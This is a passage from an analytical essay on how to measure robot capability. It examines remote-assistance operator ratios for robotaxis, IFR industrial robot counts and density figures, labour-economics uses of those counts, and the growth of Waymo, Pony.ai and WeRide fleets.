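Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies by letter how often remote sessions occurred, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the car's driving plan. Every company declined to give the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's March 2026 report of the findings.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding their figures. Waymo classed its request rates and official operator ratios as confidential, saying competitors could use them to judge its engineering progress. That is hard to reconcile with its other argument, that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how the system performs. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies define the measure differently, so comparisons could mislead. The objection is reasonable given California's experience with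 disengagements, but it is a better argument for a common definition than for withholding the figures.

Waymo and Motional described trends in remote assistance without disclosing how many requests their vehicles make per mile. Waymo wrote that continuous improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, thanks to better lane changes and avoidance. This is good evidence of progress on one problem, but it doesn't show how much the total changed. If all other requests stayed equally frequent, the total per mile would have fallen by 89%, but if they became ten times as frequent, perhaps because Motional moved to harder streets, it would have risen by 6%.

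Markey's office argues that cars which often receive help still rely heavily on people, and that this undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Markey wants federal regulation of remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that he had asked NHTSA, the road-safety agency, to investigate. His argument is too simple when a car asks for confirmation of something it could do anyway. Waymo designs its cars to do this, and they contact an agent even when the software "can confidently proceed". The share of sessions that changed the car's plan would distinguish these checks from cases where the car needed help, so the second half of Markey's question was more revealing.

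The quality of the help matters too. His office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured him that their cars would reject unsafe advice. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time. If a company pressed for shorter calls, its ratio of cars to agents would rise, but mistakes like this one might become more common.

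### What else moves the ratio

The number of cars per operator depends on who counts as an operator. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes at least 294 employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and training, so Waymo has 43 cars per agent on duty but about ten per agent employed. Some of the people who help the cars don't work for the company. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of cases in which self-driving cars stopped in harmful places, describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin until emergency workers steered it away by hand. An operator ratio would not count that help, though it took public workers' time during an emergency.

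Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day. At the assumed 15 mph, they drive for fewer than 13 hours, so only about 1,600 of the 3,000 are moving at a typical moment. That is 23 moving cars per agent, compared with 43 when idle cars are included. A company that parked more of its fleet overnight but kept the same number of agents on duty would report the same ratio of total cars to agents while doing less driving.

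The number of cars per remote agent depends partly on how readily the cars request help. A car that requests it in every doubtful case needs more agents than one that proceeds on its own, even if its own decisions would be no worse. A company might also accept a low ratio for a few years to collect data from these requests. Motional expects the plans its agents review to become training data that reduces the need for help later.

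Aurora's trucks pull off the road safely if nobody responds, so the company loses time when an answer is late. There is less room for delay when a robotaxi has a passenger inside. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are, and when they are too busy it calls in more staff, moves sessions to another centre or offers fewer cars. In that last case the number of agents limits the number of cars on the road, whereas the ratio is usually read as showing how many agents the cars need.

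Regulation and wages can also affect the number of cars per operator. Daw and colleagues counted six American states that required remote support for driverless cars by July 2019. Goodall found none that required one operator per vehicle. A rule requiring at least one operator for every ten cars would keep the ratio at ten or below, however capable the cars became. Cheap labour can lower the ratio too. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and lower labour costs make it cheaper to keep spare agents on duty.

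### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that choice. During the San Francisco power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

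The total work was probably small. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, agents would have spent 58 hours on them, about 3% of the time that 70 agents work in a day. Waymo may have had fewer agents in December, though, and a stuck car may have asked for help several times. The trouble came from the timing. If 500 cars had called in the same minute, even with all 70 agents free and qualified to answer, the last car would have waited more than three and a half minutes, long enough to block a junction.

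To answer 500 calls at once, Waymo would need 500 agents on duty, and its ratio would fall to 6 cars per agent. An operator ratio therefore depends on how busy an hour the company chooses to staff for. Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of calls. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. That change will let each agent support more cars, though most of the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could already handle a dark signal.

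Advising cars one at a time may not be enough when they block one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others in images from that Saturday. Freeing them might require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case. Tandon and colleagues list a similar failure from 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In failures like these, one cause affects many cars, so the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the number of people needed.

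### Delivery robots, shared arms and humanoids

A delivery robot that pauses on a pavement normally inconveniences few people, so its operator can leave it waiting for a minute. The company can therefore manage with fewer operators per robot than a robotaxi firm whose vehicles need help equally often. A pause on a road can be more serious. Tandon and colleagues include a 2025 case in which a food-delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and delayed a fire engine.

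For robot arms, a published ratio may cover only part of the labour. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for improving robots' control programs in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots, decides which ones need a takeover and resets the objects, while a teleoperator takes over remotely when a robot gets into difficulty. Splitting the work this way is sensible because the teleoperator doesn't have to walk between robots. The ratio is six robots per person but twelve per remote operator, so a company could double its ratio by leaving out the people on the floor. These robots were also in training, where failures are useful, so the ratio would differ in paid work.

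Humanoids are at the other end of the scale. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes control ranging from direct teleoperation to high-level supervision. In recent teleoperation systems, a person guides the limbs while the robot's software keeps it balanced. Balancing is hard, and being able to do it makes a robot more capable, but the ratio stays at one robot per operator if a person still has to guide every movement. The ratio would rise only once the robot could carry out parts of its task alone.

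A demonstration rarely reveals how many people are behind it. Sims recalls in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that the humanoids at Tesla's "We, Robot" event in late 2024 relied on human help, and that a viral video showed one falling over as it copied its operator taking off a headset. A fleet of these robots could serve paying customers with one hidden operator per robot. Even a rough ratio of robots to operators would therefore be more informative for humanoids than for robotaxis, because the difference between one robot per person and five would show whether the robots do any of the work unaided.

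Researchers have not yet solved the problems of supervising several humanoids at once. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites findings that supervising more robots increases a person's workload and can weaken their awareness of the situation, while more automation may make them complacent. It also reviews Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs human attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. But the method assumes that a supervisor can switch between robots instantly, without network delay, so real fleets would need more people than it predicts.

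### Pony.ai's case for the ratio

Wang Haojun, finance chief of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the Chinese news outlet Wallstreetcn that miles per intervention becomes irrelevant once cars run without a driver, because nobody is on board to intervene. He said investors should look instead at the scale of operations and the remote assistance ratio. The article, *The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push* (2026), illustrates miles per intervention with a Tesla owner's supervised trip across the United States, which covered 2,732 miles without an intervention. By the rule of three, that shows only that the true intervention rate was probably below one per 900 miles, so Wang has reason to doubt the trip's value as evidence.

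His argument has other merits. The ratio covers commercial driving, which California's disengagement reports left out, and it includes help that doesn't depend on how nervous a safety driver is. It also directly affects the cost of a trip. Waymo disclosed a simple head count, which is harder to slant than a judgement about which takeovers mattered.

Driverless cars still need remote interventions, and a company can count those per mile as easily as it once counted takeovers. Wang's objection applies to "intervention" as test drivers used the word, not to miles per remote session. The number of cars per remote operator also depends on how much the company drives and where. Pony.ai's trips in Shenzhen are mostly short, and Wang expects longer ones as more districts open. Short trips involve more pick-ups and drop-offs per mile, and confusion at the kerb is one reason Motional's cars need remote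 help. Longer trips could therefore raise Pony.ai's ratio with no change in its software. Expansion could lower it, because a Chinese robotaxi company has to work up from safety drivers to driverless service in each new city, and a small team covering a new city has little chance to balance busy periods against quiet ones.

Wang gave no figure for Pony.ai, and nobody outside the company can check one. His colleague Yang Zhe, a senior director at Pony.ai, has advised investors to assume that everyone in the business exaggerates and to rely on measures that companies cannot inflate. He recommends asking whether cars run without safety drivers, how many of them a customer can hail, and whether they work at rush hour and in crowded districts. He does not mention the operator ratio. Pony.ai also benefits from being judged by driverless service, but an outsider can at least test Yang's measures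 by trying to book a ride.

The ratio is most useful for tracking one company over time, as long as the count covers the same jobs and the fleet has not grown much. In the Erlang C example, going from 60 cars to 600 nearly doubled the ratio, so a start-up's reported rise from 20 to 38 over such a period would not show that its cars had improved. Agent time per mile is a better figure because parked cars do not affect it. Waymo's was at most 10.6 seconds in February 2026. If the company later drove eight million miles a week with the same 70 agents, that maximum would fall to 5.3 seconds. Part of the fall could still come from shorter calls, busier agents or fewer precautionary checks. Waymo could rule these out by publishing the number and length of its sessions.

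## What do industrial robot statistics count?

Few companies publish operator ratios, but the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has published yearly counts of factory robots since 1993. No other robot statistics cover as many countries over as long a period. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025, up 11% on the year before, and a record operational stock of 5 million, up 9%.

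### Which machines count

*World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook (Müller, 2025), defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator. It must have at least three programmable axes (directions in which it moves or turns) and be intended for industrial automation. "Automatically controlled" means it follows a task program rather than being steered by a person with a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means engineers can change its motions without altering its mechanics.

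The definition does not require cameras, learning or the ability to handle surprises. A welding arm that repeats one motion all year counts as one unit, and so does an arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a heap. The arm that Arkhangelskiy used for PhAIL would count as one unit whichever of his four models controlled it, although the best model scored twice as high as the worst.

Some of the IFR's boundaries have little to do with how hard the work is. It leaves out dedicated loaders on machine tools and machines that place components on circuit boards, because other equipment controls them. It includes the arms that move silicon wafers around chip plants, because the arms have their own control systems. It excludes manipulators that a person drives remotely. It classes a wheeled robot that carries goods as a service robot, but if the buyer mounts an arm on it, the arm counts as an industrial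 robot and the platform as a service robot. An industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar appears in both the industrial and the service statistics, so adding the two together would count some machines twice.

Most large suppliers report their installations directly to the IFR by country, industry and application. National trade associations send their own figures, which the IFR uses to check the reports and fill gaps. The IFR accepts shipment figures in place of installation figures, since suppliers often know only when a robot left the factory. A robot that leaves in December may not start work until the following year, and a reseller may send it abroad without telling its maker.

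The IFR also has to keep each company's sales confidential, so when fewer than four companies report robots in a category, it moves those robots into a broader or "unspecified" class. The rule is sensible, but it hides the kinds of work that few suppliers' robots can do yet, where a new ability would first appear.

### Flat years and busy years

Müller gives annual installations by region, in thousands:

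| Year | Asia and Australia | Europe | Americas | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 134 | 46 | 33 | 213 |
| 2015 | 161 | 50 | 38 | 249 |
| 2016 | 200 | 56 | 41 | 297 |
| 2017 | 280 | 67 | 46 | 393 |
| 2018 | 284 | 76 | 55 | 415 |
| 2019 | 255 | 74 | 47 | 376 |
| 2020 | 274 | 66 | 39 | 379 |
| 2021 | 385 | 82 | 52 | 519 |
| 2022 | 404 | 85 | 56 | 545 |
| 2023 | 382 | 92 | 55 | 529 |
| 2024 | 402 | 85 | 50 | 537 |

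The official world totals are slightly higher, at 552,946 for 2022, 541,302 for 2023 and 542,076 for 2024. Annual installations almost doubled between 2014 and 2018, fell by 9% in 2019, barely changed in 2020 and rose by 37% in 2021. The annual totals for 2022 to 2024 were within about 2% of one another.

Annual installations fell in 2019 and rose by a third in 2021 without matching changes in what robots could do. The most recent flat period in installations overlaps with the years when researchers published the papers Arkhangelskiy surveyed on robots that learn from images and verbal instructions. Müller attributes the changes in installations to ordinary business causes. For example, Europe's record of 92,393 installations in 2023 came partly from suppliers working through a backlog of orders after supply-chain disruptions.

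China bought 295,045 robots in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and 354,000 in 2025, or 59%. The Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) gives the 2025 world total as nearly 603,000. The rest of the world therefore bought about 249,000 robots in 2025, compared with 247,000 the year before, so China accounted for almost all of the 11% growth in world purchases.

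The large suppliers sell similar robots in many countries, so a real advance in the technology should raise sales in most of those countries. According to the IFR, installations in 2025 rose by 15% in India and 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. South Korea has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, and the IFR expects that to change when car makers' new investments take effect in 2027 and 2028.

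### Cars and electronics

The electronics and car industries bought 47% of the robots installed in 2024, so their investment plans alone can move the world total. Brazil is an extreme case. Installations there rose 38% in 2025 to almost 4,300. The car industry bought almost 2,100 of these, up 212%, probably because Chinese car makers were building plants there. These figures imply that Brazil's other buyers together installed roughly a tenth fewer robots than in 2024.

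The world total was nearly flat from 2022 to 2024, but purchases by some industries changed a lot. Electronics firms bought 156,920 robots in 2022 and 128,899 in 2024, while car makers went from 136,112 to 126,088. Müller writes that weak demand for battery-electric cars had limited the need for new car-making capacity. The two industries together bought 38,000 fewer robots, but the world total fell by only 11,000 because other buyers made up most of the difference. Makers of metal goods and machinery bought 34% more.

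That spread is more relevant to capability than the total, since a robot that suits many kinds of workshop has a broader operating domain than one that suits only car plants. But part of the spread may come from changes in how robots were labelled. The number of robots whose customer the IFR could not identify fell by 21,000 over the same two years, presumably in part because more robots were assigned to named industries. Cheaper robots could also have drawn in new buyers.

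Growth in the United States in 2025 followed a similar pattern. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports preliminary figures of 38,000 installations, up 11%, although installations in the car industry fell 1% to 13,500. Food producers and buyers outside manufacturing drove the recovery. Unit counts don't show what the robots do in food plants, which would help in judging whether they have new abilities.

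### From installations to a stock

Nobody counts the robots that are actually working. Japan's robot association calculates its own national stock. For every other country, the IFR assumes that a robot works for 12 years and then leaves service immediately. The stock at the end of year t is therefore the sum of the last 12 years of installations, I:

stock(t) = I(t) + I(t − 1) + … + I(t − 11)

Installations from 2014 to 2025 add up to about 5.1 million, which agrees with the published figure. The 12-year life is an assumption, and there is evidence for both longer and shorter lives. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years. Under United States tax rules, robots are written off over five years, though owners can refurbish them and keep them longer. Müller expects low-cost robots, a recent trend, to last less than five years.

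Other service lives give a noticeably different total:

| Assumed service life | Stock at the end of 2025 | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 3.9 million | 6% |
| 12 years | 5.1 million | 9% |
| 15 years | 5.6 million | 9% |

These are rough calculations from the installation series, assuming about 170,000 installations a year from 2011 to 2013. China accounts for 43% of the official stock, so if many of its newer robots are cheap and short-lived, the true stock is probably smaller than the official figure.

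The formula also smooths out changes in sales. The stock grew by 9% in both 2024 and 2025, although installations rose by 0.1% in the first year and 11% in the second. The robots dropped from the calculation in those years dated from 2012 and 2013, when annual sales were less than a third of their present level. The stock would therefore have kept rising even if sales had fallen sharply, and headlines about a record number of robots in use are almost guaranteed every year.

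### Robot density

Robot density is the operational stock per 10,000 manufacturing employees. It lets readers compare countries of different sizes, but it combines errors in the employment data with errors in the stock figure. It also rises when manufacturing employment falls. If a country's manufacturers cut a tenth of their staff and kept the same number of robots, its density would rise by 11%.

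Robot density depends heavily on the employment data used to calculate it. Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025) to the IFR yearbook gives China 567 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, the third-highest density in the world, and a global average of 177. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* later put China at 166 for the same year, in 22nd place, and the world at 132, after China's statistics bureau issued new labour data. Both Chinese densities use the same count of about 2 million robots, which implies a manufacturing workforce of about 36 million in the first case and 122 million in the second.

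Because of the revision, densities published before and after it are not directly comparable. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave a world density of 162 for 2023, and IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives 152 for 2025. Density therefore appears to have fallen, although the stock of robots grew by almost a fifth in between. South Korea's density, still the highest, fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a single year. The country probably didn't lose an eighth of its robots while installing 30,000 new ones, so another revision of the data is the more likely cause.

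Growth within one edition is safer to use, as long as the IFR has also revised the earlier years. IFR's *Roboterdichte* (2026), the German version of the latest release, reports that China's robot density rose 147% between 2020 and 2025. That is good evidence that Chinese factories automated quickly, even if the exact density is uncertain.

### How many robots adapt?

The IFR's most detailed breakdown is by application, and it has no class for adaptive autonomy. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock hits 5 million milestone* reports that handling and machine tending took 59% of new robots in 2025, and welding and soldering 16%. One subclass of handling, "packaging, picking and placing", includes both arms that lift identical boxes from the same spot and arms that sort unfamiliar goods. The IFR's other main breakdown, by mechanical structure, does not separate them either, because an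 arm with three rotary joints can run fixed or adaptive software.

Counts of collaborative robots don't show how many robots run on learned software. These robots, which made up about a tenth of installations in 2023 by the IFR's count, can work near people without a fence because they limit their force or speed to avoid hurting anyone. Many of them repeat a motion that a worker taught them by hand. National surveys don't show how many robots use learned software either. The US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey asked firms about robotics and artificial intelligence in separate questions, so its published results show only how many firms use each.

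Any estimate of the adaptive share therefore depends on guesses. Suppose that only robots installed since 2018, about 3.9 million, can be adaptive, and that 59% of them do handling work. If between 2% and 15% of those handling robots choose their own grasps or paths from sensor data, there are between 46,000 and 350,000 adaptive robots, or 1% to 7% of the stock. No survey supports the 2% or the 15%, and the calculation leaves out adaptive robots in other work, such as welding.

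The share also depends on whether it includes the many factory robots that use a camera to find a known part on a conveyor and adjust a programmed motion to match. Including them could push the share well above 10%, but these robots can handle a part in the wrong position and would fail on an unfamiliar one. The lower range fits better with Rivière and Denain's view that most industrial robots follow scripts or take remote commands, and with IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, which forecasts wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots only over the next five to ten years.

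Adaptive robots make up such a small share that a major advance could go unnoticed in the total. If there were 100,000 of them and their number doubled in a year, installations would rise by 100,000, which is less than the rise of 140,000 in 2021. An advance might also not change the total at all, because a factory that installs better software on its existing arms buys no new units.

### Mobile robots and Amazon's million

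The IFR reports service robots separately. It says suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. These are yearly shipments, so they aren't directly comparable to the 5 million industrial robots in use.

The count of service robots has grown much faster than that of industrial robots. Robohub's *2011 industrial and service robotics statistics* (2012) gives 16,408 professional service robots for 2011, about a third of them for defence, and 166,000 industrial robots. By 2025, shipments of service robots had grown about fifteenfold and installations of industrial robots less than fourfold. A machine that moves through a building among people and trolleys usually needs more adaptive autonomy than a welding arm, so growth in service robots may be a better sign of technical progress. But the category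 has also changed. Müller notes that ISO's older definition of service robots excluded industrial automation, while the 2021 definition allows it. The service statistics also include some remotely controlled devices, which the industrial statistics exclude.

Amazon's total has the same problem. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. That is equal to a fifth of the industrial robots in use worldwide, but most of Amazon's robots are mobile carriers, which the IFR would not class as industrial robots. They bring cabinets of goods to workstations, following coded markers across a floor that people normally stay out of. Central software plans their routes, so they depend on a building that Amazon arranged for them.

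Stowing robots like those Hudson and colleagues tested add very little to Amazon's total of a million robots, although they do much harder work. The total would rise by 10% if Amazon opened enough warehouses to need another 100,000 carriers, but it might hardly change if the company doubled the share of goods its robot arms could handle. Amazon said in the same announcement that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut travel time by 10%. A million robots could then make the journeys of about 1.1 million, with no change in the count.

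It is unclear how many of these machines the IFR's service-robot figures include. Amazon reported a total of about 750,000 in late 2023, so it added roughly 140,000 a year up to the announcement. That is more than the 117,000 transport and logistics robots the IFR counted worldwide in 2025. Amazon builds its carriers for its own use, so the IFR may miss many of them. Alternatively, Amazon's total may include robots it has since retired, in which case its fleet grew by less than 140,000 a year.

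### Cheaper robots and better ones

A count gives the same weight to a robot from 2011 and one from 2025. Economists have the same problem with any product that improves, such as computers, and they adjust for quality. Suppose a factory buys 100 robots at $50,000 each, and some years later another 100 at $40,000 each, and each new robot does 25% more work. The unit count is unchanged and spending has fallen by 20%, but the factory has bought 25% more work. The price of a given amount of work has fallen by 36%.

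Robohub gives the IFR's figure for 2011 robot sales as $8.5 billion, or about $51,000 per robot. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* gives a record market value of $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,076 robots installed in 2024, the average was about $31,000. On that assumption, annual units more than tripled between 2011 and 2024, while their total value only about doubled.

A lower average price can mean that makers learned to build the same robot for less, or that buyers moved to smaller and simpler robots. Exchange-rate changes and China's growing share of purchases would also affect the average. The world value is an estimate, since Müller's yearbook calculates unit prices for only five countries. The price of an arm generally leaves out the cameras, software and engineering that make it into a working station and provide most of its adaptive ability.

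*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) cites IFR price data for six rich countries showing that the average price of a robot fell by about half from 1990 to 2005, and by about four-fifths after adjustment for quality. Together, these figures imply that a 2005 robot was equivalent in quality to about two and a half 1990 robots. An unadjusted count would have missed that improvement. But a quality adjustment has to use features that suppliers can list, such as speed, precision and the load an arm can lift. A robot could improve on all of these without getting better at handling objects it was not programmed to expect.

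### Robot counts in labour economics

Economists have used the same series mainly to study how robots affect jobs and productivity. Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, measuring robots per million hours worked. They estimated that greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. They assumed that a tenth of the stock wears out each year, rather than using the 12-year rule. Their assumption would give a stock of roughly 3.6 million in 2025 when applied to the installation series above, instead of 5.1 million.

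Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), looked at local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. The IFR does not publish robot numbers for small areas, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had at the start:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local workers × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

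They also adjusted the second term for the industry's growth. In a hypothetical town where car plants employ 10% of workers and gain 20 robots per thousand workers, while every other industry gains 0.2, exposure is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 2.2. A town with no car plants would have an exposure of 0.2. By comparing areas with high and low exposure, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

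The IFR data limit such studies. Müller notes that the figures combined all of North America up to 2010, so a study of American robots before then has to use a total that includes Canada and Mexico. Car makers also bought so many of the robots that the results depend heavily on what happened to towns with car plants, which had other troubles in those years. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this by treating the car industry separately.

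A count suits these questions because the economists want to know what happens to workers when firms install more robots. For that, they need to know where the robots went and roughly how many there were. They do not need to know whether firms bought them because robots had improved, prices had fallen or wages had risen, as long as the reason did not itself change local employment. Someone who studies capability does need to know which reason applied.

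Acemoglu and Restrepo came closest to separating the reasons industries adopt robots. To remove the influence of local conditions, they predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in several European countries. An industry that adopts robots across countries at the same time is probably responding to something its members share. That could be better technology, but it could also be cheaper robots or a boom in demand for cars, so even this measure does not isolate robot capability.

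Their estimate is an average for the robots of 1990 to 2007, which mostly welded, painted and moved parts in factories. Robots that could sort mixed goods or clean offices would compete with different workers, so multiplying the number of such robots by 0.2 would be a poor way to estimate their effect on employment.

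## What do robotaxi fleets and humanoid shipments show?

The IFR counts fixed and adaptive machines in one total, which can hide a new ability. Robotaxi figures largely avoid that problem because cities don't rearrange their streets for robotaxis. Figures for humanoids, robots with a roughly human body, should avoid it too, since their makers promise machines that can work in places built for people. The robotaxi and humanoid totals have both grown quickly, but they count different events. A robotaxi company usually earns a fare for each trip, whereas a humanoid maker normally earns its money when the robot leaves the factory, whatever the buyer does with it.

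### Waymo's cars, rides and cities

Tracking Waymo's growth over time requires combining company statements with press reports. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and Waymo gave its own fleet and ride totals in February 2026. For September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's city-by-city tally. The October figures come from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf), which also repeats a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, about the company's plans.

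| Date | Vehicles | Rides a week | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | about 50,000 | a few |
| February 2026 | 3,000 | over 400,000 | – |
| September 2026 | at least 3,800 | – | 13 to 15 |
| October 2026 | about 4,000 | over 500,000 | 15 |
| End of 2026 (reported plan) | 8,000 | – | – |
| End of 2027 (reported plan) | 20,000 | – | – |

The last two rows are a different kind of figure from the others. Waymo added about 1,000 cars in the eight months to October, or roughly 30 a week, and would have to add about 380 a week to reach 8,000 by the end of December. In November, InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* still put the fleet at around 4,000.

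The number of cities is the least precise of the three measures. Herger writes that Waymo serves 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14, and then notes that counting San José separately makes 15. The count also treats San Francisco, with over 1,200 cars in his table, the same as Tampa, with a few dozen. Service area also leaves out the number of cars. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports an expansion equal to about a sixth of the area in Herger's table, but the number of cars on the new streets matters just as much to passengers. In September, Los Angeles had more than seven cars per square mile and Phoenix had fewer than two.

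### What a driverless fleet reveals

A fleet of driverless cars is better evidence of capability than an equal number of factory arms, partly because a robotaxi company is generally responsible for what its cars do around the public. It therefore has a strong reason to keep a car off the road until serious failures are rare, whereas a factory can put a fence round an unreliable arm and still use it.

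Insurance premiums give a rough outside estimate of that risk. According to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a results filing, the premium on the company's newest cars fell by 19% at renewal. Insuring one now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate claims, so their prices are more informative than a safety slogan. But the premium per car also depends on how far the car drives and on the company's bargaining power, and the filing does not separate these effects.

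Driverless cars also have no safety driver to correct a mistake before the public notices, so a car that fails may stop in the road. ChoZan's *China's Robotaxi Market* describes a system failure in Wuhan in March 2026 that affected at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, and disrupted traffic. Police reported no injuries.

Remote staff can still hide some failures, but California collects figures on their work. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. In the third quarter of 2026, the data show 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. The count probably leaves out requests that a car sends while it keeps moving, which would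 explain why the rate is so much lower than Waymo's number of agents implies.

Collisions fell more clearly. Waymo reported 201 in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. The rate, which includes any contact, however slight, was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters that the CPUC has published in this format.

The public can also see failures that the company would not have chosen to publicise. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and a video of it circulated widely. On 11 November, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions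 into active construction zones, and said similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the recent construction-zone cases, and suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

These events show a specific weakness that a fleet total cannot. Waymo had already halted freeway rides for more than two months before resuming them at the end of July, and the same type of error recurred in November. Its operating domain therefore shrank twice in a year when its fleet and list of cities kept growing.

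### Rides per vehicle

The number of rides can rise because a company has more cars or because each car does more work. The two effects multiply:

rides per week = vehicles × rides per vehicle per day × 7

Waymo's figures work out to 19 rides per vehicle per day in February 2026 and 18 in October. The fleet grew by a third and rides by a quarter, so nearly all the growth in rides came from adding cars. Both ride totals are minimums ("over 400,000" and "over 500,000"), so the small drop in rides per vehicle may not be real.

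Waymo's cars are evidently less busy in its newer markets than in California. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. Herger's table lists more than 2,100 Waymo cars in the state, which means about 24 rides per car per day. If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week in all, its roughly 1,850 cars elsewhere gave about 11 rides a day each, or about 15 if the total was 550,000. Lower use is to be expected where people are only beginning to use the service. The newer markets also pull down the average for the whole fleet, so a falling average need not mean that established cities are losing customers.

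Herger's own estimate shows how easily such calculations go wrong. He starts from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars, and scales that up to about 4 million a month nationwide. That is more than 900,000 a week, nearly double the reported figure. The 1.4 million probably covers all of California, since the whole state averaged only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August. Scaling it by California's share of the fleet gives about 2.5 million a month, or 570,000 a week, which is much closer to Waymo's own total.

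Total miles can also grow faster than useful work. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Passenger miles still rose, but only by about 5%, because trips were longer on average. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown summer demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that Waymo was still recovering from the freeway pause. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Empty miles still test the driving software, so total miles are a reasonable measure of experience, but passenger miles are a better measure of useful work.

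Rides per vehicle is also an imperfect measure of skill. It falls if customers take longer trips, because each car can complete fewer rides, and it rises if the company has too few cars on the road and people have to wait. A company could also raise it by withdrawing from quiet suburbs.

### Other robotaxi fleets

Pony.ai and its Chinese rival WeRide publish fleet sizes more regularly than Waymo. *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* (Wang, 2026) gives the totals for early February, and *Robotaxi revenue surges fivefold* (Lee) gives Pony.ai's total at midyear. WeRide's latest figures are from its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

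| Company | February 2026 | Midyear | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | 1,159 | 1,975 (30 June) | 2,768 (30 September) |
| WeRide | 1,023 | over 1,800 (31 July) | over 2,300 (31 October) |

Pony.ai is aiming for 3,500 cars by the end of the year, so it needs to add 732 in the last quarter, after adding 793 in the third. That target is much closer to its recent pace than Waymo's target is to Waymo's. WeRide reports a fleet of about 4,100 driverless-capable vehicles, but that total includes buses and street sweepers. Comparing it with Waymo's 4,000 cars would wrongly suggest that the two robotaxi fleets are about the same size.

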